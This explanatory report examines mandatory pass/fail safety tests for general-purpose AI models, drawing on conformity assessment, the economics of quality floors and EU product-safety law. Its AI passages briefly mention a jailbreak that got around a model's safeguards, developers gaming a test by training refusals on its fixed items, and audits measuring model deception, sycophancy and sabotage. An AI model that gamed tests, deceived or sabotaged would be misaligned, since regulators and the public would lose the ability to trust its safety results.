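# Mandatory pass/fail safety tests for general-purpose AI models

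## What is a minimum conformance test, and why would a regulator want one?

A minimum conformance test has a fixed procedure and a pass mark that a product must meet to enter or stay in public use. This report is about whether regulators should set such tests for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which firms can build into many products. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude.

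An early Financial Times article, *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, argued that AI should not be exempt when no government would let a new drug go on sale without thorough testing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judged industry self-regulation unlikely to be enough and suggested that governments might license the release of the most capable models. By June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, was asking for mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two months later vetting in the United States was still voluntary, as Sexton complained in *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way.

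### The five parts of a test

Suppose a regulator decides that every public chatbot must refuse at least 95% of 300 dangerous requests, such as requests for a nerve agent recipe or for help in shutting down a hospital's computers. To turn that decision into a test, the regulator has to specify the object being tested, the procedure, the pass mark, the tester and the consequence of failing. International standards bodies call the whole activity conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements.

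The object is whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC's examples include products, processes, services, designs and people. For the chatbot, the regulator must identify a version by specifying the model, its standing instructions, its filters and the date. If the firm later changes the filters, it is offering the public an untested version.

The procedure specifies how to get a result. For example, testers might send each of the 300 requests once, in English, in a fresh conversation, and two graders might apply a written rule for what counts as a refusal. These choices all affect the score. A chatbot that refuses a request the first time may comply the fifth time, and the graders' rule has to cover replies that open with an apology and then supply half the recipe.

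The pass mark here is 285 out of 300, so a model can fail up to fifteen items and still pass. Unless the regulator adds weights, every failure counts the same, and giving out fifteen nerve agent recipes lowers the score no more than giving out fifteen guides to picking locks.

The tester may be the firm itself (a first party), someone with a user's interest in the product (a second party), or a body that is independent of the firm and has no such interest (a third party). Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an outside consultant who works under the firm's control still counts as a first party, and a regulator that protects consumers can count as a second party because it represents users.

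The law sets the consequence of failing. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows for a negative outcome but expressly leaves out the concept of compliance. A regulator might keep a failing chatbot off the market, fine its maker, or simply publish the score. Without a consequence, the 300 requests are a benchmark, a set of test items for comparing models.

### Other ways to regulate the same chatbot

Safety rules can be prescriptive, performance-based or management-based. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, for example by requiring every chatbot to have an output filter of a certain design. A performance-based rule specifies the result and lets the firm choose the means. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan for and manage its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes this as directing firms into a planning process aimed at public goals. In many countries,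 for example, food safety law requires processors to work out where contamination could enter their production lines and write a plan to control it. All three types of rule can fail. A firm under a prescriptive rule may install the filter and stop looking for anything better, a firm under a performance-based rule may meet the target while evading its purpose, and a firm under a management-based rule may write a plan that nobody follows. Regulators tend to choose management-based rules where hazards vary from firm to firm and results are hard to measure, and critics of testing say both are true of AI.

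A minimum conformance test is a narrow kind of performance-based rule because it specifies both the required result and how to measure it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes current AI standards as almost exclusively process-based and argues instead for standards that state what a system must demonstrably be able to do before deployment.

A graded rating also uses measurement, but it doesn't bar any product from sale. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies from A to F, using evidence on 37 indicators. The best overall grade was a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, and three companies failed but could still sell their products. A rating also shows differences between products that fall on the same side of a pass mark. In a pass/fail test, a chatbot that refuses 286 of 300 requests gets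 the same pass as one that refuses all 300.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it and a reviewer decides whether it holds. The chatbot's score might be one piece of evidence, along with how quickly staff spot misuse and how determined the likely attackers are. A reviewer can catch dangers that aren't on any fixed list. But the outcome also depends on who the reviewer is, because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether an argument holds, though not about whether 284 is less than 285.

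A licence is the state's permission to supply something. FindLaw describes checks on entry to the market, during the work, and on the outcomes. Passing a test can be one condition of a licence, but a licensing authority usually weighs more than a score. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" of this kind, where a regulator unconvinced by independent tests could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training of the model. Under a bare pass mark there is nothing to negotiate, and a chatbot that reaches the mark goes on sale even if the regulator has doubts about it.

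### Model, system and service

People use "the AI" to mean the model, the system or the service. The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus whatever a firm builds around it, including standing instructions, input and output filters, and tools for tasks such as searching the web or running code. The service is what the public uses, with its accounts, age checks, usage logs and bans for abuse. One company may make all three, or a small firm may rent a large developer's model and build the rest.

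Suppose the bare model in the example refuses 240 of the 300 requests. Its developer adds a filter that blocks 50 of the remaining 60, so the finished chatbot refuses 290 and passes. A second firm rents the same model without the filter for a homework app, which refuses 240 and would fail. If the developer also releases the model as a free download, anyone who downloads it gets the version that refuses 240.

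A good score can also mislead. A model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently once a firm connects it to a laboratory's ordering system. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues more generally that AI is usually a component, that the behaviour of the whole depends on how the components interact, and that the tolerable rate of error depends on the field of use. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, objects on these grounds to relying on tests before release, since a tester cannot predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when it was certified. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has co-founded several AI and data companies, would still keep such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous assessment of real-world behaviour.

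The choice of what to regulate also determines who bears the burden. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of regulating models argue that this concentrates the burden on developers and leaves users free to deploy the technology as they like. Regulating how AI is used spreads the burden and can deter customers from adopting it. A single conformance test of a model could serve thousands of products, but it would miss whatever their makers add or leave out. Testing each service would measure what people actually use, but would require thousands of tests.

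### The case for a mandatory floor

A floor is the lowest level of safety that the law accepts. The argument for setting one through a mandatory test has four premises: buyers cannot tell how safe a model is, competition puts careful firms at a disadvantage, voluntary commitments do not change what the least careful firms do, and a pass mark is cheap to enforce and easy to understand.

The premise about buyers comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes used cars as its example. When sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not, good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price reflects average quality, so owners of the best cars keep them off the market, which lowers the average further. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) asks whether a minimum quality standard would help.

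Leland's model, in its simplest form, lines sellers up by quality $q$ from 0 to 1. A seller of quality $q$ could earn $R(q)$ doing something else, and $R$ rises with $q$. Buyers pay a price $p$ that depends on the average quality and on the quantity for sale. With no standard, everyone up to some level $q^*$ sells, the average is $q^*/2$, and the market settles where

$$R(q^*) = p(q^*/2,\; q^*).$$

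A seller with quality just above $q^*$ would raise the average and benefit every buyer, but stays out because it cannot charge for that benefit. The market therefore supplies too little quality. If a regulator bans everything below a quality level $L$, the average becomes $(q^*+L)/2$ and the quantity $q^*-L$. Buyers lose the lowest-cost sellers, but the higher average raises the price, which draws in better sellers.

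Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on where the floor is set and how much buyers value quality. If the price is $0.5 + 1.5 \times$ average quality $-$ quantity, and $R(q) = q$, then total welfare (the value to buyers minus the cost to sellers) is 0.16 with no floor. A floor at 0.43 raises it to 0.33, but a floor at 0.9 lowers it to 0.09 because very few sellers remain. If buyers value quality at less than it costs to supply (0.8 in place of 1.5), even a low floor reduces welfare.

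A walk-through of the model on the blog Healthcare Economist says a standard is more likely to help when buyers care a good deal about quality, demand responds little to price, and quality is cheap to provide. It adds that certification, which informs buyers without banning anything, would probably do better where it is affordable. Michael Metzger reworked the model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that the lemons problem is general, but concluded that it cannot justify a minimum standard by itself, because the standard may or may not help.

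This premise fits AI in that buyers have certainly lacked information. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually against their own previous model, so customers could not compare rivals. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four leading models and found their safeguards very uneven. But public comparisons like this also remedy the lack of information. If customers moved to the better-protected models soon after such results appeared, publishing the results would serve the purpose of a minimum standard, and the premise would lose most of its force.

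In Leland's analysis, though, the buyers themselves suffer from bad quality, as does a user who gets wrong medical advice from a chatbot. If a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, the victims are other people, and even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to pay extra to protect them. For such hazards, the case for a minimum standard rests on harm to third parties and doesn't depend on buyers lacking information.

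The main evidence on competition comes from Anthropic's own policy. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on all developers, and if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. This pattern across four firms is better evidence than Anthropic's stated reason, which proves little because a company explaining a broken promise has an obvious motive to blame its rivals.

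GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how risk can build up across releases. Some companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what competitors have already released, and accept a small increase. If each of fifteen successive releases added 5% to the risk of the previous one, the total would double, even though no single decision looked reckless.

Rinehart (2026), however, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the rush to release has given developers strong reasons to build better tools for finding misbehaviour. In automated audits during 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI showed less deception, sycophancy and sabotage, though xAI was an exception. This counts against the premise, but mainly for faults that annoy paying customers. It is weaker evidence about safeguards that protect other people and irritate some users.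 A record of firms that held back a model for safety reasons without falling behind competitors would be more telling. FAR.AI mentions one leading developer that did delay a launch until stronger biological and cyber safeguards were ready.

Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that safety attracts customers and others have to follow. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Steven Adler (2025) accepts that competition produces some improvements, since unreliable models upset customers, but argues that it doesn't ensure every developer acts safely. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published the first version of its own. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies.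 Four more joined later, and twelve had published when METR compiled its list. The companies that lag behind matter more than their market share suggests, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

This premise would fail if the weakest companies caught up without being required to, and the evidence on that is mixed. Between editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh despite publishing a fuller framework. A minimum test also has limited reach. The three companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and French, and a national test binds only companies that want to do business in that country and does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

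The premises about competition and laggards are also central to the argument for mandatory audits. A developer can see a danger in its own model and still be unable to delay its release unless competitors do too, so an outside body with the power to stop releases has to make everyone wait. That argument supports some kind of compulsion, but an independent review of each developer's safety case would satisfy it, and many who make the argument doubt that a few scripted tests are enough. The case for a short test with a pass mark has to rest on the claim that it is cheap and clear.

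Sexton's memo gives some support for a minimum test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic assessment (the memo asks for at least $100 million a year). Even on that budget, a regulator can afford to send 300 requests. A published pass mark would also make it clearer how models are judged. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that in effect suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told officials. The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although Sexton considers it similarly capable, and later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why. With a published pass mark, officials could have put both models through the same test. Sexton,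 however, recommends a "holistic" evaluation, which would cost much more than a checklist.

The test's low cost is also easy to overstate. Chen and Serfes (2012), in *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, point out that economic models of minimum standards mostly assume that firms comply, while in many industries some low-quality firms do not. For the chatbot, the regulator would have to check that the version on sale is the version that passed, retest after updates, and write new requests whenever the old ones leak. If all this cost about as much as a proper review, the premise that the test is cheaper would be false. A clear pass/fail result could also mislead, if surveys showed that the public takes a pass as proof of safety. FAR.AI, which published its own minimum standard alongside its leaderboard, warns that meeting the standard certifies nothing,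 while failing to meet it is informative.

Mandatory tests also impose costs on firms, and small firms would bear more of the burden. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, from September 2026, observes that the company was asking for things large laboratories already do, whereas a small firm would have to build a department to meet the same requirements. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to draw the same accusation. Leland's paper gives it some theoretical support, concluding that an industry that sets its own minimum standard will probably set it too high. A short public test is less open to this charge than a long list of required documents, provided that the incumbents do not write it.

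Even a well-founded minimum standard can fail in practice. Firms can tick boxes, doing what a rule literally requires without attending to the danger behind it. They can also game the test, improving their results without a matching improvement in safety, as when a developer trains its chatbot to refuse the 300 requests in the test but not other harmful requests. Finally, the minimum can become a maximum, either because firms gain nothing by exceeding it or because the law forbids other authorities to require more.

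## How does EU product law turn broad safety requirements into tests?

Steam boilers were among the first products subject to compulsory safety tests. They exploded so often in the nineteenth century that owners and insurers organised inspections before most governments did. Boiler owners in Mannheim founded an inspection association in 1866, a forerunner of Germany's TÜV testing companies. In 1905, a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The state issued boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers later wrote a code that many states made law. Electrical testing stayed private for longer. In 1894, William Merrill, an engineer whom insurers had sent to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, opened what became Underwriters Laboratories. No general federal law required its mark on a lamp or a heater, but insurers,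 city inspectors and shops came to expect it.

In both cases engineers wrote the test, and a state or an insurer imposed the consequence of failing. EU product law divides the work in much the same way, though the European Community took almost thirty years to adopt this approach.

### Why the detailed directives stalled

In the 1960s each member state had its own product rules, so a manufacturer might have to redesign and retest the same machine for every country. The Council, where national governments vote, tried to replace these rules with common directives that contained all the technical detail. A 1984 directive on lawnmower noise, for example, set limits of 96, 100 or 105 decibels depending on the width of the cut, and described how to measure them. The treaty required unanimity, so any government could hold up a directive over a detail that mattered to one of its manufacturers. Some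 negotiations lasted ten years or more, and the technology changed while they continued.

The Low Voltage Directive of 1973 had already taken a simpler approach to electrical equipment. It set general safety objectives, such as protection against electric shock and dangerous temperatures, and left the details to technical standards.

Then in 1979 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided the *Cassis de Dijon* case. A German importer wanted to sell a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol, but German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25%. The Court held that Germany needed a good reason, such as protecting health or consumers, to keep out a drink lawfully sold in France. The Community therefore needed less legislation. Common rules mattered mainly where governments did have a good reason to block each other's goods, which for manufactured products was usually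 safety.

The Council combined these ideas in a resolution of 7 May 1985 on a "New Approach". Directives would contain only essential requirements, meaning broad safety aims that bind every maker. European standards bodies would write the technical details in voluntary standards. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to those standards met the essential requirements. A maker who did not follow the standards could still sell the product but would have to prove that it met the essential requirements. The first New Approach directive, in 1987, covered simple pressure vessels, and one on toys followed in 1988.

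Legislation did speed up, but the New Approach was not the only reason. At almost the same time, the Single European Act, in force from July 1987, ended the national veto over most single-market laws by letting the Council pass them by qualified majority.

In 2008 the EU consolidated the method in the New Legislative Framework. Regulation 765/2008 covers the accreditation of testing bodies and the general principles of the CE mark, and Decision 768/2008 provides model clauses and procedures for legislators to copy into individual product laws. The Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) counts 30 legal acts aligned with this model.

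### One teddy bear, from requirement to CE mark

The Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation will replace in 2030, requires toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, to be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. This is an essential requirement, and it applies to a teddy bear's plastic eyes, for example. It is easy to understand, but a laboratory can't test it as written because it doesn't specify how hard a child pulls or how large the parts must be.

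To get those details, the Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. CEN covers most products, CENELEC covers electrical goods and ETSI covers telecommunications. A committee of member states votes on the request first, and the standards body may decline it. Commission officials can attend drafting meetings and comment, but they cannot vote or dictate the technical content, according to the Commission's reply to questions about AI standards from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

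A technical committee of experts appointed by national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, then drafts the standard. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on the final text. For the bear, the main standard is EN 71-1, which covers the mechanical and physical properties of toys.

EN 71-1 turns the directive's sentence about swallowing into a procedure with a pass mark. The tester twists the bear's eye with a torque of up to 0.34 newton metres, then pulls it. If the eye is more than 6 mm across, the tester increases the pull to 90 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms, and holds it for ten seconds. If the eye comes off, the tester drops it into a small cylinder that represents a young child's throat. The cylinder is 31.7 mm wide, with a slanted bottom between 25.4 and 57.1 mm deep. The bear fails if the eye fits entirely inside, in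 any position, without being squeezed.

EU law sometimes sets the pass mark itself and leaves only the test method to a standards committee. Under an annex to the Toy Safety Directive, for example, the paint on a teddy bear's eyes may release no more than 23 milligrams of lead per kilogram, a limit the Council lowered from 160 in 2017. The test method is in a separate standard, EN 71-3. The tester keeps scrapings of the paint in dilute acid at body temperature for two hours, roughly as if a child had swallowed them. Having politicians set the limit makes sense when the dispute is mainly over how much harm to accept.

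When a standard is finished, the European Commission assesses it against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission, the standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. Its requirements must also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 71-1 fits this description well because its cylinder test examines the toy, not how the factory manages safety. The Commission can refuse a standard that falls short. It found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, unsuitable for the EU's AI Act, partly because the two define risk in fundamentally different ways.

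If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. This gives it legal effect as a harmonised standard. A bear that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means national authorities must presume it is legal with respect to the hazards the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. They can still withdraw a toy that proves dangerous even though it passed every test.

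Governments and the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. In 2015 it restricted the reference for a standard on earth-moving machines after objections that drivers could not see enough of their surroundings. Machines built to the standard were no longer presumed to meet the legal requirements on visibility.

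The maker analyses the bear's hazards, has it tested and puts the results in a technical file, which it keeps for ten years. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the product, and attaches the CE mark. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product meets EU law. Usually no authority has seen the toy, though many shoppers take the mark for an official seal of approval.

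Public authorities do most of their checking after sales begin. Under market surveillance, inspectors can demand the technical file, buy bears from shops, test them, and order a withdrawal or recall. *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports on a 2026 sweep of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products. More than four in ten lacked legally required details, such as the name and contact details of a responsible person in the EU. The sweep did not measure how many of the products would have failed a physical test.

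### When the maker can test its own product

The bear's maker could do all this without an outside body. For other products the law requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under a particular law. Legislators can choose from sixteen assessment procedures, called modules, which Decision 768/2008 groups into eight families.

| Module | What the assessment covers | Role of an outside body |
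|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production, both checked by the maker | None in the basic version; variants add supervised product tests |
| B | The design, usually with a sample | Examines the design and issues a certificate |
| C | Whether production matches the design approved under B | None in the basic version; variants add supervised product tests |
| D | The maker's quality system for production | Approves and audits the system |
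| E | The maker's quality system for final inspection and testing | Approves and audits the system |
| F | The finished products | Tests every item or a statistical sample |
| G | A single, individually made product | Examines that product |
| H | The maker's quality system from design to final testing | Approves and audits the system; a variant adds a design examination |

Module B covers only the design, so a product law pairs it with another module that covers production. Otherwise, a factory could send one well-made teddy bear to the laboratory and then sell 50,000 with badly glued eyes.

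Each product law determines which modules manufacturers may use. Most ordinary electrical equipment falls under module A, whether or not the manufacturer follows the standards. Respirators, harnesses for work at height and other equipment that protects against the most serious dangers always need a notified body to check both design and production. For pressure equipment, the outside checks increase with the energy an explosion would release.

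Toys come in between. A toymaker may use module A if harmonised standards cover all the relevant hazards and the maker has applied them in full. If no such standards exist, or the maker has not fully applied them, a notified body must examine the design under module B. The maker must also go to a notified body if it considers the toy unusual enough to need outside verification.

The modules also mix different kinds of rule. The pull test is performance-based, while modules D, E and H are closer to management-based rules. These three suit a factory that makes thousands of identical items, because testing every one would be too expensive. But the assessor then spends more time on procedures and records than on testing the toys, and some notified bodies have missed serious dangers as a result.

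### How voluntary is a voluntary standard?

Harmonised standards are formally voluntary. A toymaker can use a different test from the one in EN 71-1, or a new way of attaching a toy's eyes that no standard covers. But a notified body must then assess the toy, which adds fees and delays, and it will probably judge the new design by comparing it with EN 71-1. A small toymaker with an ordinary teddy bear therefore has little practical alternative to the standard.

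Makers of electrical equipment have more freedom not to follow a harmonised standard. They can assess their own products either way, but without the standard they lose the presumption of conformity and need better evidence if an inspector checks the product. Makers of construction products have far less choice. Where a harmonised standard covers a product such as cement or insulation, the maker generally has to declare its performance using the methods in that standard. Whether a standard is voluntary in practice therefore depends a good deal on what the product law requires of a company that doesn't follow it.

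Customers can also make a private test compulsory in practice, even when no law requires it. In *Fra.bo*, decided in 2012, a private German association, DVGW, refused to extend its certificate for copper water-pipe fittings made by Fra.bo, an Italian company. The company's sealing ring had not undergone a new test of 3,000 hours in water at 110 °C. German law presumed that fittings certified by DVGW were compliant. Fra.bo could legally sell uncertified fittings, but almost all German customers bought certified ones. The Court of Justice held that EU rules on the free movement of goods applied to DVGW because in reality it controlled access to the market. The case involved no harmonised standard, so it doesn't show how makers fare under the New Approach itself.

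Regulators could make a test for general-purpose AI nearly mandatory without requiring it by law. A voluntary standard might be enough if firms that meet it are presumed to comply with the law and the alternative way to show compliance is slow and expensive. If the alternative costs little, a pass mark in a harmonised standard might not bind the least careful firms, which are the ones a mandatory floor is supposed to reach.

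### The Court of Justice and the status of standards

The Court of Justice has considered two questions that arise if a private standard works like a law: whether courts can interpret it and whether the public should have access to it.

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14) began when cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings of a youth centre in Dublin. The crushed stone beneath the building had caused them because it contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier for selling unfit stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such material. On 27 October 2016 the Court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published a reference to it, even though a private body wrote it.

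Under the same judgment, the Irish court didn't have to use the standard's test methods when deciding whether the supplier had broken the contract. The presumption that the stone was fit for use also didn't settle whether it was good enough under Irish sales law. A company that passes a test can therefore still lose in court if the product is defective.

According to the European Commission, the ruling also underlined its duty to monitor the drafting and check the final text. The Commission responded with new guidance for its officials and a revised template for requests. It also moved references to harmonised standards from the information series of the Official Journal to the legislation series, which fits their new status.

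*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P) was about free access to these standards, which national standards bodies usually sell. Two non-profits, one American and one Irish, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court held that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because the standards formed part of EU law and people must be able to know what the law is. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

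The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards once it has published their references, but argues that drafts, minutes and experts' comments have no legal effect and remain confidential. Under this reading, the public can see the 90-newton figure but not the discussion that produced it, and has few ways to find out whether a company persuaded the committee to lower it.

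### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the Ombudsman about the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that rules with legal effects on people's rights should come from a more open process. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and to make consultants name their clients.

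In its reply, the European Commission defended the role of industry, arguing that turning a legal aim into a technical specification takes people who know how to build the product, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. A small-business group, SBS, chaired the working group responsible for several of the main standards. The European trade union confederation led the work on inclusiveness, and a consumer association had experts in every working group.

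The questionnaire is weak evidence. The Commission held no official statistics on who took part and could see only which national body had appointed each expert. "Independents" may include consultants with paying clients, which was part of the complaint. A headcount is also a poor measure of who has the time to draft the text and attend every meeting. The EU pays the four official groups for consumers, small firms, workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year, for standards on everything from toys to telecoms. The Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

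Companies are voting members of ETSI and once had more direct influence over it. A 2022 amendment reserved the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national standards bodies. This addresses the concern that companies vote on their own obligations, but not the concern about who drafts the text before a vote.

The better reply to the complaint is that elected legislators set the essential requirements, and the Commission can refuse a standard that doesn't meet them. This reply is stronger when the requirement is precise. A committee writing a test for teddy bears has limited freedom, because children's strength and the size of their throats rule out most of the numbers it could choose. The AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy leaves a committee far more room. The Commission might accept either 90% or 99%, so a committee that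 picks between them is deciding how many mistakes the public should put up with. Legislators who want to make that choice themselves can put the number in the law, as they did with lead in toys.

### The revision now under way

The EU is revising this framework. A June 2026 briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes three linked revisions, grouped as the "European Product Act", to the regulations on standardisation and market surveillance and to the 2008 framework.

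The Commission proposed the new standardisation regulation on 6 October. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim documents while a full standard is being developed. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. The proposal would also create free online collections of standards developed under EU law, in line with the Court's rulings. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and the old system's trouble keeping up with software among the reasons for the reform.

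If no adequate standard arrives in time, the Commission can in some fields write "common specifications" itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. The proposal would clarify when it may do so. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) had argued in *Common Specifications* that they should remain a tool for well-defined exceptional cases, with better safeguards for openness and participation. Common specifications would weaken the objection that industry writes the rules, but the Commission would need enough engineers of its own. On 3 December, the business groups SBS, SMEunited and EBC welcomed the proposal's aims in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), but called for stronger representation of small companies.

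Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal, and the other two revisions were less advanced. On 5 October TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, still described the reform of the 2008 framework as upcoming. It asked for an EU agency to reduce the large differences in how countries apply and enforce product rules. A draft law described in Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a fee for market surveillance and centralise enforcement.

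### What made the method work

The New Approach worked best for products like the toy bear, which stay the same after testing. The maker doesn't update a bear after selling it, and if the factory does its job, later bears will closely match the one tested. When the maker changes the design, it can usually tell which tests to repeat.

Standards committees also knew which hazards to test for. Doctors had seen children choke on small parts for generations, and the accidents showed roughly which sizes and shapes were dangerous. When a new hazard appeared, such as small powerful magnets that can pinch and tear a child's gut if swallowed, regulators learned of it from injuries and the committee added a test. Learning from injuries is slow and grim, but it works tolerably well if each accident harms few people and a recall can remove most of the remaining products.

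Different laboratories could also repeat the measurements. A laboratory in Porto and another in Helsinki can both pull with 90 newtons and use the same cylinder, so a maker has little to gain by looking for a more lenient laboratory. The pull test is also close to the actual danger, which is that a child could pull the eye off. And the committee had time, because a standard that takes six years is still useful for teddy bears. The Commission now hopes for four years, but ChatGPT has existed for only about that long.

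EU legislators have already changed the method for products that lack some of these qualities. The 2023 Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour can change through machine learning, such as one that determines when a machine must stop for a person. Unlike a toymaker, the maker of such a component can't avoid this assessment by following a harmonised standard.

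In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's research service, the JRC, called for clear requirements and results that others could verify, but thought it might be impossible to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expected the standards, which are now late, to focus on how providers should choose and justify their own. Under such a standard, two companies selling similar systems could set different pass marks and both comply.

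## Do certification bodies catch unsafe products, or do they check paperwork?

A certification body checks whether products or companies meet a standard and certifies those that do. The EU's notified bodies do this work, and many are private businesses paid by the companies they check.

### How a certifier gets its authority and its income

A business that wants to certify others usually has to show a national accreditation body that it is competent. Each EU country has only one accreditation body, such as Germany's DAkkS, which must operate as a non-profit. The accreditation body's assessors examine the certifier's staff, methods and safeguards against conflicts of interest, watch some of its audits, and return at regular intervals. A notified body also needs a designation from its government.

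Much of this supervision concerns procedures. The accreditation body checks that the certifier follows its own procedures, and under the assessment modules based on quality systems, the certifier checks that the maker does the same. All three can do their jobs as described without anyone cutting open a finished product.

The maker chooses and pays its notified body. It can compare quotes from any body in the EU with the right designation, and switch later. Suppose a certifier has doubts about a product from a client that brings it €30,000 a year in profit. If it refuses the certificate, it will probably lose that profit. If approving the product carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a scandal that costs the certifier €10 million, the expected loss is only €10,000 a year, so a certifier that cared only about money would approve it.

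Certifiers reply that their business depends on trust, so leniency would ruin them. This argument is good where the maker's customers can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, but weaker where the maker needs the certificate only to sell legally, because a lenient certifier's certificate gives it the same right to sell.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. From 1997 its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system and visit periodically to check that PIP was applying it. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the implants' design file. The directive allowed unannounced visits and product tests but did not expressly require them.

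PIP's file specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, NuSil, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that he had ordered employees to hide this from the inspectors. The employees had time to do so because TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance. In those years it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

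Surgeons reported that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medical products regulator went to the factory and found the unapproved silicone. The regulator took the implants off the market, but by then about 300,000 women worldwide had them. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 16 February 2017 that notified bodies were involved in order to protect patients, but that the directive gave them no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business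 records. They had to take all necessary steps only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply. National law would determine whether a patient could claim damages.

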